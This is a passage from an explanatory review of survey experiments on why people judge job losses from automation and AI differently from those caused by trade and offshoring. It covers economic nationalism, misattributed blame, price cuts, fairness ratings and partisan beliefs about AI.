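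A sense of safety could explain why people react little to automation, but it does not obviously explain why they react more to trade, because most people are safe from trade too. Manufacturing employs fewer than one in ten Americans, as Wu notes, and imports barely affect most other jobs. Most of the people who demanded tariffs after reading about Creekstown were not garment workers. Baccini and colleagues likewise found that respondents' own economic vulnerability did not explain their reactions. A sense of safety could still explain the difference if people greatly overestimate their own exposure to trade. Wu does cite evidence that people overestimate the extent of globalisation, for example the size of the immigrant population, but those are beliefs about the country and not about their own jobs.

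Being replaced by a machine may also hurt in a different way from being replaced by a person. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but preferred robots when they imagined losing their own job. Being replaced by a robot hurt their self-worth less, probably because people don't expect to compete with software on equal terms. However, it made them more worried about their economic future.

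That could make displaced workers less angry, but it does not explain the reactions of bystanders. Based on these findings, bystanders should object more to robots than to human replacements, yet the Creekstown readers objected more to workers in France and Cambodia. The difference may be that the replacements in Creekstown were foreign.

### Who gains from the change?

Chaudoin and Mangini argue that nationality explains the difference. In their formal model, they assume that most people care to some degree about whether their country can supply its own needs, which they call economic nationalism. An American who cares about this dislikes offshoring both because it eliminates jobs and because it makes the country depend on imports. The same person has mixed feelings about American-made robots, which also eliminate jobs but help the country produce and export more.

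In the model, some change such as a new machine or a new trading partner makes the country richer overall, but leaves one group worse off. The government can respond in two ways. It can limit the change itself, with a tariff or a restriction on automation, or it can let the change happen and transfer money from the winners to the losers. After the government has acted, the two groups have these incomes:

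winners' income = I + αA(p) − t

losers' income = I + (1 − α)A(p) + ℓ(t)

Each group starts with I, and the country's total gain is A(p), which shrinks as the limits, p, become stricter. Because α is greater than 1, the winners gain more than the country as a whole, and the losers end up with less than they started with. The government takes a transfer, t, from the winners, and the losers receive ℓ(t), which is less than t because taxing and paying out money wastes some of it, and the waste grows with the transfer.

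Chaudoin and Mangini illustrate this with a case where each group starts with 10 and the change adds 10 in total. With α at 1.25, the winners end up with 22.5 and the losers with 7.5. Under the formulas they chose, a transfer of 1 costs the winners 1 and gives the losers about 0.7, while a limit of strength 1 costs the winners 1.25 and gives the losers only 0.25. Someone who cares only about incomes would therefore start with transfers and turn to limits only once transfers reached about 4, when waste would make further transfers no better value than limits.

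An economic nationalist also cares about the limits for their own sake. A limit on offshoring cuts imports, which she likes, so she wants a stricter limit than the effect on incomes alone would justify. Because that limit also saves some of the jobs, she wants smaller transfers. A limit on American automation holds back an American industry, so she wants a looser limit and relies more on transfers.

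Nationalism could explain both why politicians who attack trade say so little about machines and why anger about trade has not led to larger benefits for people who lost their jobs. Chaudoin and Mangini report that by April 2020 Donald Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, and "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29. They argue that this was good politics, because nationalist voters agree with each other about restricting imports but disagree about restricting American technology.

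Their experiment with the General Motors plant gives the idea some support. The model predicts how people divide their support between policies, not how much support they give in total. People who read that American technology had replaced the workers gave 39.5 per cent of their total support to unemployment benefits, compared with 37.4 per cent if the technology was foreign and 36.4 per cent if the jobs had gone overseas. This fits the model, as does the larger share for limits on automation when the technology was foreign, because the response to foreign machines was closer to the response to offshoring.

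Moving jobs overseas rather than to another American state raised the share of support that went to tariffs by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Chaudoin and Mangini suggest that respondents saw offshoring as a bigger shock and so wanted more of every policy, which would have made a change in the shares harder to detect. That is possible, but similar explanations could be found for most disappointing results.

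Even where the predictions held, the differences were only two or three points. The experiment also varied where the technology came from but did not vary how nationalist the respondents were. Some people may distrust Chinese companies such as Alibaba, whose headquarters the article showed, and they could have given the same answers without caring about national self-sufficiency.

Still, nationality explains better than the other accounts why people show little interest in jobs lost to other parts of the same country. Chaudoin and Mangini quote the economist Adam Posen's estimate that for every American manufacturing job lost to Chinese competition, about 150 jobs were lost to similar-feeling shocks in other industries. The public has mourned those losses far less. Even people who don't believe that machines are fair or harmless may react less to a loss when no foreigner profits from it.

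### Misattributed blame

Perhaps people do object to losing jobs to machines but hold immigrants or foreign workers responsible, a pattern called misattributed blame. On this view, the backlash against automation has already happened, but observers have mistaken it for a backlash against trade.

Wu looked for signs of this in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of American voters. Respondents had described their work in their own words, and Wu used the descriptions to assign 2,652 of them to detailed occupations. Wu then scored each occupation from 0 to 1 for how easily computers could take it over, using well-known estimates by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford.

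People in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. After controlling for education, income, party, nationalism, feelings about other ethnic groups and exposure to imports, people at the highest possible risk had about 1.6 times the odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration as people at the lowest, and about 1.4 times the odds on trade. Wu found no significant link between risk and views on offshoring, but 70 per cent of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it, which left little variation to explain.

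These workers might be right to worry about trade, because jobs that a computer can do are often jobs that a foreign worker can do. Wu therefore repeated the analysis using only people whose work cannot easily move abroad, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The links with immigration and trade were about as strong as before. Imports pose little threat to these people's jobs, so their opposition to trade looks more like displaced anxiety than self-interest.

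The check works less well for immigration. Immigrants do wait tables, so a waiter who wants fewer of them may be right about his competition, even if, as Wu argues from economic research, immigration has little effect on wages overall.

Wu suggests that people make this mistake partly because a factory that closes and reopens abroad is easy to see and photograph, while automation mostly happens out of public view. News about trade also tends to be negative. Politicians find it easier to campaign against foreigners than against software. In 2016, Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate to acknowledge the problem of automation, and her campaign website mentioned it six times. When the election survey asked respondents to name the country's most important problem, three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

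These findings are consistent with misattributed blame, but the survey did not ask people what they thought had caused their troubles. The risk scores may also reflect more than exposure to automation, because jobs that are easy to automate tend to have low pay and little prestige, and people who hold them may have other reasons for disliking trade. Wu's controls for income and education reduce this problem but cannot eliminate it.

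The results for past automation are also mixed. Among people still in the labour force, those in heavily automated occupations were more favourable to trade, perhaps because they had kept their jobs and gained from the machines. Among people who were unemployed or had left the labour force, those whose former occupations had automated more were more opposed to trade and immigration. The theory predicts this for people who lose from automation, though Wu could not tell which of these respondents had lost a job to a machine.

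Ladreit had one group read about layoffs with no stated cause and another read that machines had caused the layoffs. In the first group, respondents who said they had once lost a job to a machine were 0.42 standard deviations more supportive of limits on immigration than other respondents, and 0.27 more supportive of tariffs. In the second group, the gaps were only about 0.16 and 0.17, and neither was statistically significant. Ladreit takes this as evidence that mistakes about the cause of job losses have contributed to hostility to trade and immigration.

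This conclusion is open to two objections. First, these respondents said later in the same survey that a machine had taken their job, so they were not blaming a foreigner for it. At most, they assumed that foreigners were behind the layoffs in the article. Second, the drop may be due to chance. With the two policies combined, the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.20, but both figures are uncertain enough that a change of that size could easily appear without any real difference. The gap fell further, to 0.05, in the group that first read about the government's effectiveness. That drop is more suggestive, but it still falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

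Zhang's experiments are the most direct evidence against the theory. If people opposed trade because they were wrong about what had destroyed jobs, correcting them should have softened their views, but it did not. Zhang thinks economic anxiety may not be the main driver of right-wing populism, and suggested to Axios that people may instead feel threatened by out-groups such as immigrants and foreign workers. Chaudoin and Mangini are also sceptical, because people tend to understand issues that directly affect their own employment better than most other issues.

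The theory need not assume that people misidentify the cause of job losses, however. Wu's 2023 experiment starts from the observation that Americans like technology even though they worry about its effect on jobs. When something they consider desirable threatens jobs, people may choose to protect domestic workers by other means, such as restricting foreigners, whom they believe to be competing for the same jobs. Someone who reasons this way knows that automation is the cause, and may think that a country with fewer jobs should keep them for its own workers.

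According to Ladreit's summary of that experiment, reading about automation had no average effect on support for restricting trade or immigration because partisans of different parties reacted differently. Overall null results, such as those Zhang and Ladreit report, may therefore also hide groups that do react.

Wu also found that reading about automation increased demand to restrict companies' use of new technology, but Ladreit found no such demand. Two differences in design may explain the discrepancy. Wu's control group read nothing about job losses, so the rise may partly be a reaction to layoffs of any kind. And Ladreit asked about "regulating the ways in which firms operate", a vague phrase that may not have made respondents think of machines. Wu's result still suggests that people will object to the technology itself when researchers give them a clear way to do so.

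Worry about automation can affect how people treat immigrants even when people are told that automation is causing the layoffs. The psychologists Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz asked participants to decide what percentage of different kinds of workers a company should lay off. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, participants who read that the company was adopting technology to automate many tasks chose to lay off a larger share of immigrants than participants who read about a restructuring. Some may have assumed that immigrants did the work the technology would take over. But if hostility to outsiders was the reason, it did not depend on confusion about what was causing the layoffs.

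### If AI threatened most occupations

The belief that machines threaten only other people would be the hardest to sustain, especially among office workers. In Golin and Rauh's survey, people who learned that their own occupation was at greater risk than they had thought wanted higher taxes, a larger basic income and a union. They did not become noticeably more attached to either party, though there were signs that more of them would not vote. Their preferred tax on income generated by robots rose by only about two percentage points, even for the largest possible gap between the estimated risk and their own guess. Losing the belief that they are safe might therefore lead people to demand compensation more than limits on AI, although a warning in a survey is milder than watching colleagues lose their jobs.

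Blaming foreigners by mistake would also become harder. Wu's account relies on automation being gradual and out of sight, but an employee who trains the software that replaces her team knows the cause. People who know the cause may still choose to restrict foreigners to keep the remaining jobs for citizens. The 2023 experiment suggests that support for such restrictions could persist even when people are no longer confused about the cause, and a shortage of work would make the restrictions more appealing.

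The effect on judgements of fairness is harder to predict. A firm's reasons for buying a machine are no worse because other firms are buying them too. However, the unions that accepted new technology expected their members to keep their jobs or be compensated, and that expectation would be less reasonable if most occupations were shrinking at once. The 60 per cent of Ladreit's respondents who already preferred limits on replacing people would then have a more urgent reason to ask for them.

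Nationality also matters, but its effect depends on where the technology comes from, not on how many jobs it takes. Chaudoin and Mangini expected that if China and other countries became major suppliers of automation, American nationalists would want to restrict it, possibly including automation made in the United States. Their argument also implies that the United States is a special case. In a country that imports its AI, a new system both takes jobs and makes the country more dependent on foreigners, the combination that has made offshoring so unpopular among Americans.

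## What makes replacing workers seem fair or unfair?

Most of the experiments described so far compared machines with other causes of job loss. But firms that install the same machine can differ in whether they use the savings to cut prices and in how many factory workers they dismiss. Magistro and colleagues held the cause of the job losses constant and varied consequences like these. The consequences affected how fair participants considered the firm, and the price of the product had the largest effect.

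### One decision, described in three ways

In March 2022 the researchers surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. They used an online panel with quotas for age, sex and region, and included fewer people over 65 because they focused mainly on people of working age. Everyone read about a manufacturer that was introducing a new computer-based technology to raise productivity. The rest of the text differed between three groups.

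A sixth of the sample read only about the drawbacks, in a text the researchers modelled on the Creekstown story. In it, an employee of 20 years called the change devastating and predicted that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Another sixth read a vague account of drawbacks and benefits, which said that production would become cheaper, the product's price could fall, and some jobs would appear while others disappeared. The remaining two-thirds read a longer introduction along the same lines and then saw four tables with exact figures.

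Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the company's decision was fair. The average was 3.23 among people who had read only about costs, 3.37 among those who had seen exact figures, and 3.68 among those who had read the vague account. All three averages are above the midpoint of 3, so even people who had read only about costs leaned slightly, on average, towards calling the decision fair.

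The researchers had not expected the vague account to rate higher than the exact figures. They think respondents who saw no numbers imagined a better outcome than the tables showed. In the average table, the price fell by about 21 per cent, the firm hired 67 specialists and dismissed 100 factory workers, and the factory workers who stayed took a 25 per cent pay cut. The most generous combination of prices and job numbers received an average rating of 3.60, close to that of the vague account. Some of the goodwill towards automation may therefore depend on people imagining something like the best case.

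The costs-only text also differed from the others in tone, because it was the only one to feature a worker, who described a disaster. Part of the 0.45-point gap between that text and the vague account may reflect sympathy for him rather than the missing information about benefits.

Respondents also said whether they would have made the same decision if they had been the company's chief executive. Among people who had read only about costs, the average answer was 3.42, according to the appendix to Magistro and colleagues' article. The same group's fairness rating was lower, at 3.23, so some people would apparently replace workers even though they hesitate to call it fair. The vague account also made respondents more willing to automate, but the exact figures did not.

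### What a price cut is worth

The tables make it possible to quantify each consequence. In the American and Canadian versions, every firm began with 200 AI and data specialists earning $100,000 a year and 200 assembly and factory workers earning $30,000. The figures after the innovation varied at random, as did the product, which could be a car, a plane, a smartphone or a vaccine.

Suppose a car maker adopts the technology. It hires 50 more specialists and raises their pay to $125,000. It also cuts its factory workforce from 200 to 50 and the remaining workers' pay from $30,000 to $20,000. In one version of the table, the price of a car stays at $25,000, while in the other it falls to $12,500 and everything else is the same.

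Across all the tables, firms that left their price unchanged had an average rating of 3.19, and firms that halved it had an average of 3.52. If a price cut matters as much for the car maker as for the average firm, the best estimate of the difference between its two versions is about 0.33, equivalent to a third of respondents moving up one point on the scale. A cut of only 20 per cent, to $20,000, raised the average rating about three-quarters as much as halving the price.

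The table below gives the effect of each change, averaged over all the other features.

| Change | Effect on rated fairness (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Price falls by 50 per cent instead of staying the same | +0.33 |
| Price falls by 20 per cent instead of staying the same | +0.24 |
| Specialists increase from 200 to 350 instead of staying at 200 | +0.10 |
| Specialists increase from 200 to 250 instead of staying at 200 | +0.08 |
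| 50 factory workers remain instead of 150 | −0.08 |
| Remaining factory workers earn $25,000 instead of $20,000 | +0.08 |
| Specialists earn $150,000 instead of $125,000 | −0.01 (no detectable effect) |

Halving the price mattered four times as much as keeping 100 more people in their jobs. The effects also seem to add up. The best combination of price and job numbers scored 3.60 and the worst 3.09, a gap of 0.51, almost exactly the sum of the three separate effects. If so, a firm that halved its price, dismissed 150 of its 200 factory workers, cut the pay of the rest by a third and hired no specialists would be rated about as well as a firm that kept its price the same but chose the most generous option for its workers in every respect.

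Even the worst combination scored slightly above the midpoint. The researchers describe the difference between the worst and best combinations as a move from neutrality to weak support. They consider that large for reading a short text once, and think persistent campaigning by politicians could have a larger effect.

### Why prices count for so much

Magistro and colleagues suggest that lower prices feel more personally relevant than other people's job losses, because everyone buys things while job losses affect particular industries. They add that the media have covered prices less than jobs, which may have made the information about prices more striking. If the first explanation is right, people's fairness judgments partly reflect how the decision benefits them.

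A different explanation is that a price cut shows the firm sharing its savings. The introduction to the tables told respondents that production costs would fall and that the price could fall too, so a firm that left its price unchanged was visibly keeping the savings. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from self-interest, because a lower price always benefited buyers and showed the firm sharing its savings at the same time. Plane makers and smartphone makers got similar fairness ratings overall, even though few respondents were likely to be in the market for a plane. This is only weak evidence against self-interest, because it does not show whether a price cut counted for less when the product was a plane.

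Prices may also be easier to take in. After the first table, Magistro and colleagues asked respondents how much cheaper the product had become and how many workers the firm had employed before and after. Halving the price raised the fairness rating by 0.44 points among respondents who answered both questions correctly, but made no difference among those who got both wrong. The researchers intended the questions as a test of economic knowledge but acknowledge that they may have measured attention. Either way, the average effect of 0.33 points probably understates how people react to a price cut they have noticed.

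Price cuts are likely to be harder to notice outside a survey. To justify including a 50 per cent cut, the researchers point out that Ford's Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to $240 in 1924, and that the cost of ChatGPT to developers fell by 90 per cent in three months in 2022 and 2023. The public bought the Model T, but the buyers in ChatGPT's case were largely other businesses, which may or may not pass the saving on. If an insurer replaces its claims handlers with software and premiums rise by 3 per cent instead of 5, few of its customers will know they have gained.

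The wage results fit the idea that people judge a firm against the terms its workers are used to. Respondents judged the firm almost as harshly for cutting the remaining factory workers' pay by a further $5,000 as for dismissing 100 more of them, but they did not judge it more favorably for paying the specialists another $25,000. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Respondents may also have been unimpressed by a raise for people who already earned more than three times as much as the factory workers. They did judge the firm more favorably for creating specialist jobs, but most of the improvement came from the first 50.

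Among American respondents, only price had a detectable effect on ratings. Respondents in the other three countries reacted to price, job numbers and wages, though most strongly to price. The researchers suggest that prices are especially prominent in American thinking about automation. That may be so, but only about 1,300 Americans saw the tables, and a sample of that size could miss an effect as small as 0.08.

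Education made about as much difference as prices did. Among respondents who answered both questions about the table correctly, people without a college degree rated the firms' decisions about a quarter of a point lower than graduates did. The gap was larger among those who answered both incorrectly. Information about costs and benefits had a similar effect across education levels, so telling people about the benefits would probably raise both groups' ratings without closing the gap.

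### Fairer, but no change in policy

After the fairness question, respondents rated eight government policies on the same five-point scale. Retraining was the most popular, at 4.04 in the costs-only group, followed by more social spending on laid-off workers, at 3.66. A tax on companies that replace workers with machines scored 3.51 and a job guarantee 3.50. Trade barriers scored 3.27 and limits on skilled immigration 3.02.

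Magistro and colleagues did not find the effects they had expected, which were that people who read only about costs would favour policies that protect jobs, and people who saw the benefits in figures would favour retraining. Compared with the costs-only text, neither of the other two texts changed support for any policy by more than 0.07 points, and chance could easily explain all of these differences. The only exceptions were within single countries, where the vague account lowered support for social spending in the United States and for trade restrictions in Canada. But eight policies, two comparisons and four countries amount to 64 tests, and about three should look significant by luck alone.

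The two kinds of answer may differ partly because the fairness question was about the company's decision, while most of the policies were about the workers. Someone can think that a firm had good reason to automate and still want the state to retrain the people it dismissed. Support for help was also already high among respondents in Ladreit's experiment who had read about layoffs with no stated cause. Nearly three-quarters of them supported retraining, and a similar share supported financial assistance.

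This explanation works less well for the tax on automation, which is aimed at the firm, because people who think better of the firm should be less keen on taxing it. The experiment may have been too small to detect this effect. If each one-point rise in perceived fairness reduced support for the tax by 0.2 points, the vague account, which raised fairness by 0.45 points, would reduce support by 0.09. That is about the margin of error for that comparison. The measured fall was 0.035. The data therefore rule out a strong link between fairness and support for the tax, but not a modest one.

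Another limitation is that respondents who saw the tables rated fairness after each one but answered the policy questions only once, at the end. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would want fewer restrictions after reading about a halved price than after reading about an unchanged one, the comparison in which perceived fairness changed most clearly.

Views on regulating AI seem similarly hard to move. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* reports an experiment in which some respondents read about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work, while a placebo group read nothing on the subject. The researchers expected the news to raise support for regulation, especially among people who read about their own kind of job, but the average effect was modest.

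### Arguments about who benefits

The texts in these experiments gave facts about a firm and accused no one of wrongdoing. The text that did shift both perceived fairness and policy views was the political argument Jeffrey used in Britain, that the rich gain from automation at workers' expense.

This seems to conflict with Ladreit, whose American respondents were slightly more likely to say that firms were justified after reading about machines, and no more likely to support government intervention. The two experiments differed in at least three ways, each of which could explain the discrepancy.

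The studies differ most obviously in their wording. Ladreit's article about the food company did not mention owners, executives or where the savings would go. Jeffrey's respondents read that the winners were gaining at the losers' expense. Someone who reads only about a layoff has to work out who gains from it, and may never think to.

The control groups also differed. According to Magistro and colleagues, Jeffrey's control group read nothing about automation or job losses, so any difference between it and the other respondents could come from the argument about the rich, the news of job losses, or both. Ladreit's control group had read about a large layoff, so Jeffrey's design was likely to produce larger effects even if both studies had used the same text.

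The researchers also asked different questions. Ladreit asked whether it was fair for these workers to lose their jobs and whether businesses are justified in replacing people. Jeffrey asked whether the inequality that results from automation would be unfair. A person might accept each firm's decision and still object if all those decisions make the same people richer.

Another experiment suggests that wording is the most important of the three. Jeffrey and Konstantinos Matakos told Americans about the risk that automation will increase inequality. Ladreit reports that this information had little effect on views about redistribution, though it did seem to change the views of people who had recently suffered a setback at work. The British experiment covered the same subject but gave respondents an argument instead of information. The experiments also took place in different countries, so the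 comparison is only suggestive.

The effects in Britain were strongest among better-educated respondents, a group Jeffrey expects automation to affect more in future. They may have felt more exposed than before, although feeling vulnerable did not by itself raise support for redistribution in the experiment. They may also have been more used to following arguments about inequality. If AI does take office work, the people it harms could be the ones who respond most to this kind of message.

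### Job losses, profits and new jobs

Dual entitlement is the idea that workers have a claim to their usual terms and firms to their usual profit, but none of these experiments varied the firm's profit. The evidence on profit comes from *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026), which reports results from SCOaPP-11 (Societal Challenges, Public Opinion and Public Policies), a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Sweden, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

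The article's summary dates the fieldwork to spring 2024, while the body dates it to between 2024 and 2025. The difference matters somewhat, because AI systems improved a great deal over that period. Either way, the respondents, unlike the people in the 2022 experiments, had heard of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images). They also answered before the public arguments of autumn 2026 about whether to slow AI development.

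In every country, most respondents wanted an independent body to oversee generative AI. Britons were the keenest, with over 80 per cent in favour, while Italians and South Koreans were the least keen, at about 60 per cent. Other polls found similar support in Britain. In a survey described in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89 per cent said independent regulation of AI was important.

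Americans also support oversight of AI, but it is less clear who they want to do it. In an October 2026 poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The same month, in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry to regulate it. People may want both, or may approve of any respectable-sounding body a pollster offers them. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a regulator, and they can want one because of fraud, privacy or dangerous systems as well as jobs. Support for a regulator is therefore weak evidence about whether people think it unfair to replace workers.

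Sacchi and Buzzelli found that people's demand for strict regulation of AI at work depended on how AI affected jobs and profits. Demand was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI created new jobs alongside the losses. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario mattered more than ideology. Supporters of the radical right were as sensitive to the scenario as anyone else.

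The effect of new jobs fits the results for specialists in the conjoint tables. In both cases, the new jobs need not have gone to the people who lost the old ones, and a dismissed assembly worker is unlikely to become a machine learning specialist. People seem to give a firm some credit for its total number of jobs, even if they would not consider someone else's new job a replacement for their own.

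People in the eleven countries judged a firm most harshly when it gained nothing from replacing its workers. This is harder to reconcile with dual entitlement. If people judged automation as Kahneman's respondents judged wage cuts, they should be harshest on a firm that profits from dismissing its staff.

One possible defence of dual entitlement is that it excuses harm to workers only when the firm's normal profit is under threat, and a firm that makes no extra profit is not necessarily in trouble. If the firm was doing well before it dismissed its staff and did equally well afterwards, it had no excuse, and by that standard respondents would be right to want strict rules. This explains why they disliked the scenario but not why they disliked it more than the one in which the firm profited, since that firm had no excuse either and also gained at the workers' expense.

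It seems more likely that people were judging whether the change benefited anyone, and cared less about whether the workers themselves benefited. Dismissals that make nobody better off only do harm, whereas extra profit benefits someone, and respondents may expect some of it to reach other people through investment, taxes or pay. Lower prices and additional jobs also raised fairness ratings in the four-country experiment. The specialists' pay rise doesn't fit this explanation, because it benefited someone too but didn't make the firm's decision seem fairer.

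Another possibility is that respondents were choosing a remedy as well as judging fairness. If a firm makes money by replacing its workers, the government can tax the profit and compensate them. Otherwise there is nothing to share, and preventing the dismissals is the only way to help. Someone who thought the profitable layoffs more unfair could therefore still want stricter rules for the unprofitable ones. In Chaudoin and Mangini's model, people similarly turn to limits when transfers become too wasteful.

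American polling gives this reading some support. In a survey described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, 55 per cent agreed that technology companies should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates, nearly twice the share who preferred the statement that companies should profit as much as the free market allows. The larger group treated AI profits as a reason to make companies pay for job losses.

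The statement combined two demands, however, so respondents who cared about only one had to accept both or neither. It also concerned the companies that develop AI, whereas the survey in eleven countries concerned firms that use it. A small business that buys software and lets two clerks go may get more sympathy than the company that sold it the software, and its customers may give it more credit for a price cut. Dual entitlement's most distinctive prediction is that people will forgive a struggling firm for automating and blame a thriving one, but there is little direct evidence for or against it. Someone could test it with the design that Magistro and her colleagues used, by adding the firm's profit to the table and varying whether the firm was making money before it automated.

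## Will AI be judged like earlier machines or like foreign competition?

So far, people have judged AI more like a machine than like foreign competition. When researchers asked about AI and offshoring in the same experiment, respondents preferred AI. But most of this research dates from 2023 and 2024, before many employers had begun to blame AI for layoffs. People could also be less forgiving of AI than of factory robots because companies name it when they announce cuts, developers can train it on the output of the people it replaces, and it can do the work of office staff, who mostly gained from earlier technology.

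### AI compared with offshoring

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025) ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada, reported in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. Each scenario involved either generative AI or offshoring and described its effects on jobs and prices. The researchers varied these effects, which let them compare reactions to AI and to offshoring when the effects were alike.

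Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, and Democrats had the strongest preference. In every scenario, price changes mattered at least as much as job changes, which fits the earlier finding that price cuts do the most to make a firm's automation seem fair. Since prices mattered this much for offshoring too, lower prices don't explain the preference for AI.

Offshoring is so unpopular that comparing AI with it sets a low bar. In *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) report that support for AI fell when a scenario linked it to job losses. They take this to mean that people expect new technology to bring economic benefits rather than costs. If so, the goodwill is conditional, like that of the American unions that accepted new machines as long as their members did not suffer. Democrats tended to stay optimistic about AI even when it displaced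 workers, while Republicans became more sceptical.

Support was also more mixed among Canadians than among Democrats. This may be partly because the best-known AI companies are American, since Chaudoin and Mangini's argument implies that people are warier of automation when the technology is foreign. But nationality can't explain the responses of Republicans, who live in the country that makes the technology.

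The evidence on how AI compares with robots concerns what people expect, not what they think is fair. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. In their control group, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24 per cent expected it to increase the number, compared with 61 and 21 per cent for industrial robots. People therefore expected much the same from both, although robots had been in factories for decades and ChatGPT was two years old.

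### Using ChatGPT

People may warm to AI when they use it themselves. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested this in July 2023 on 1,041 working-age British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. Respondents had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

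People who used ChatGPT were no more likely to expect that software, or a person with better technical skills, would take their job. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for people like them and good in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. The researchers had predicted that users would be more afraid of losing their jobs and would think worse of AI.

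Users nevertheless gave more support to government training for everyone who wants it. There was weaker evidence that they also wanted the government to guarantee jobs and a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed. Haslberger and colleagues think that users expected to gain from AI but worried about others who might lose out through no fault of their own. This attitude resembles the usual lenient view of machines, in which the technology is acceptable but the people it hurts deserve help. The researchers had not registered this explanation in advance and say it needs further testing.

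The averages also combine opposite reactions from men and women. After using ChatGPT, men became more supportive of help for the unemployed and women became less supportive, each by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The rise in support for training came entirely from men.

The experiment is a weak guide to how people will react when an employer uses AI to replace them. ChatGPT helped the respondents for about half an hour, and no firm was saving money on their wages. All of them had also chosen to open an account, although 23 per cent said they never used it.

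Similar caution applies to *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), in which American workers rated whether they wanted AI to take over particular tasks in their jobs. They favoured this for 46.1 per cent of the tasks, even after the researchers had prompted them to consider job loss and reduced enjoyment. But giving up the dull part of a job is different from losing the job, and employers may automate more than the dull part.

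Of the reasons workers in the study gave for resisting AI, 45 per cent concerned its accuracy or reliability and 23 per cent concerned replacement. If AI becomes more reliable, the most common objection should weaken, but workers would have more reason to fear replacement.

### Watching AI do your own job

Reactions are more divided when workers see AI do their own work. Gallego, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *What if you see it?*, surveyed about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, in 98 occupations that generative AI directly affects. Some watched a video of ChatGPT doing the main task that people in their occupation do most often.

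On average, the video made workers more optimistic about the technology's effects, but a substantial share felt more threatened. Threatened workers gave more support to regulating technology and to redistribution, while optimistic workers gave less support to both. Threatened workers also felt warmer towards what the researchers call "backlash" parties.

Battiston and colleagues summarise the study differently, reporting that the video affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for classic redistribution. The summaries may differ because the responses of threatened and optimistic workers cancelled each other out on redistribution but not on regulation. The results may also have changed between drafts, as the study is unpublished and an earlier abstract, Anelli's *What if you see it?*, mentions 176 occupations instead of 98.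 The effect on views about regulation is the safer finding because both accounts report it.

This finding differs from that of Golin and Rauh's survey, in which workers saw their risk only as a percentage. Bad news there raised support for redistribution but hardly changed the tax on robots that workers preferred. From a percentage, a worker can learn that she may need insurance, but in a video she also sees what might replace her. That could make limits on the technology seem more relevant, although the two studies also differed in country, year and sample.

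### Who people expect to win and lose

Whether people forgive a firm for using AI may depend on whom they expect it to benefit. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, later published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians. They asked what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would complement or replace workers' skills. They then used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers, to find which beliefs went together.

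Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the analysis produced four types of belief. In public, the researchers usually describe two broad camps. "Complementers" think that AI will enhance workers' skills and help the economy grow. "Substituters" think that it will replace workers, push down wages and increase inequality. Magistro and colleagues describe the substituters as the slightly larger camp.

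Borwein and colleagues found that people who see AI as a threat expect it to harm consumers as well as workers. In the conjoint experiments, price cuts greatly improved people's opinion of a firm, but respondents were told that the price had fallen and had no reason to doubt it. Someone who expects AI to make products worse or more expensive will not give a real firm credit for a price cut she doesn't believe is coming. The experiments may therefore overstate how lenient people will be.

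Complementers also want government to help workers adapt, for example through education, while substituters want it to delay the job losses. Substituters therefore treat AI much as many people treat trade, because they want to stop the losses instead of softening them. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that the policies substituters prefer include limits on immigration and taxes on companies that replace people with robots.

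Politicians could therefore use AI as an argument against immigration. The Parti Québécois, a Quebec political party, has proposed using automation and robots instead of immigrants to fill labour shortages. Magistro and colleagues think that American Republicans could adopt this idea. However, the people most likely to support it want less immigration, and many of them are substituters who also want to tax robots.

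In the United States, substituters leaned Republican and complementers leaned Democratic. This correlation could arise because people choose a party based on their economic beliefs, or because they take their view of AI from politicians they already trust. Both surveys were complete by the end of 2024, and the divide may have changed since then. President Trump has embraced AI, as Northeastern University notes. By November 2025, the Pew Research Center was reporting that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life.

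Repeated surveys would show whether beliefs about AI are changing. Magistro will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*.

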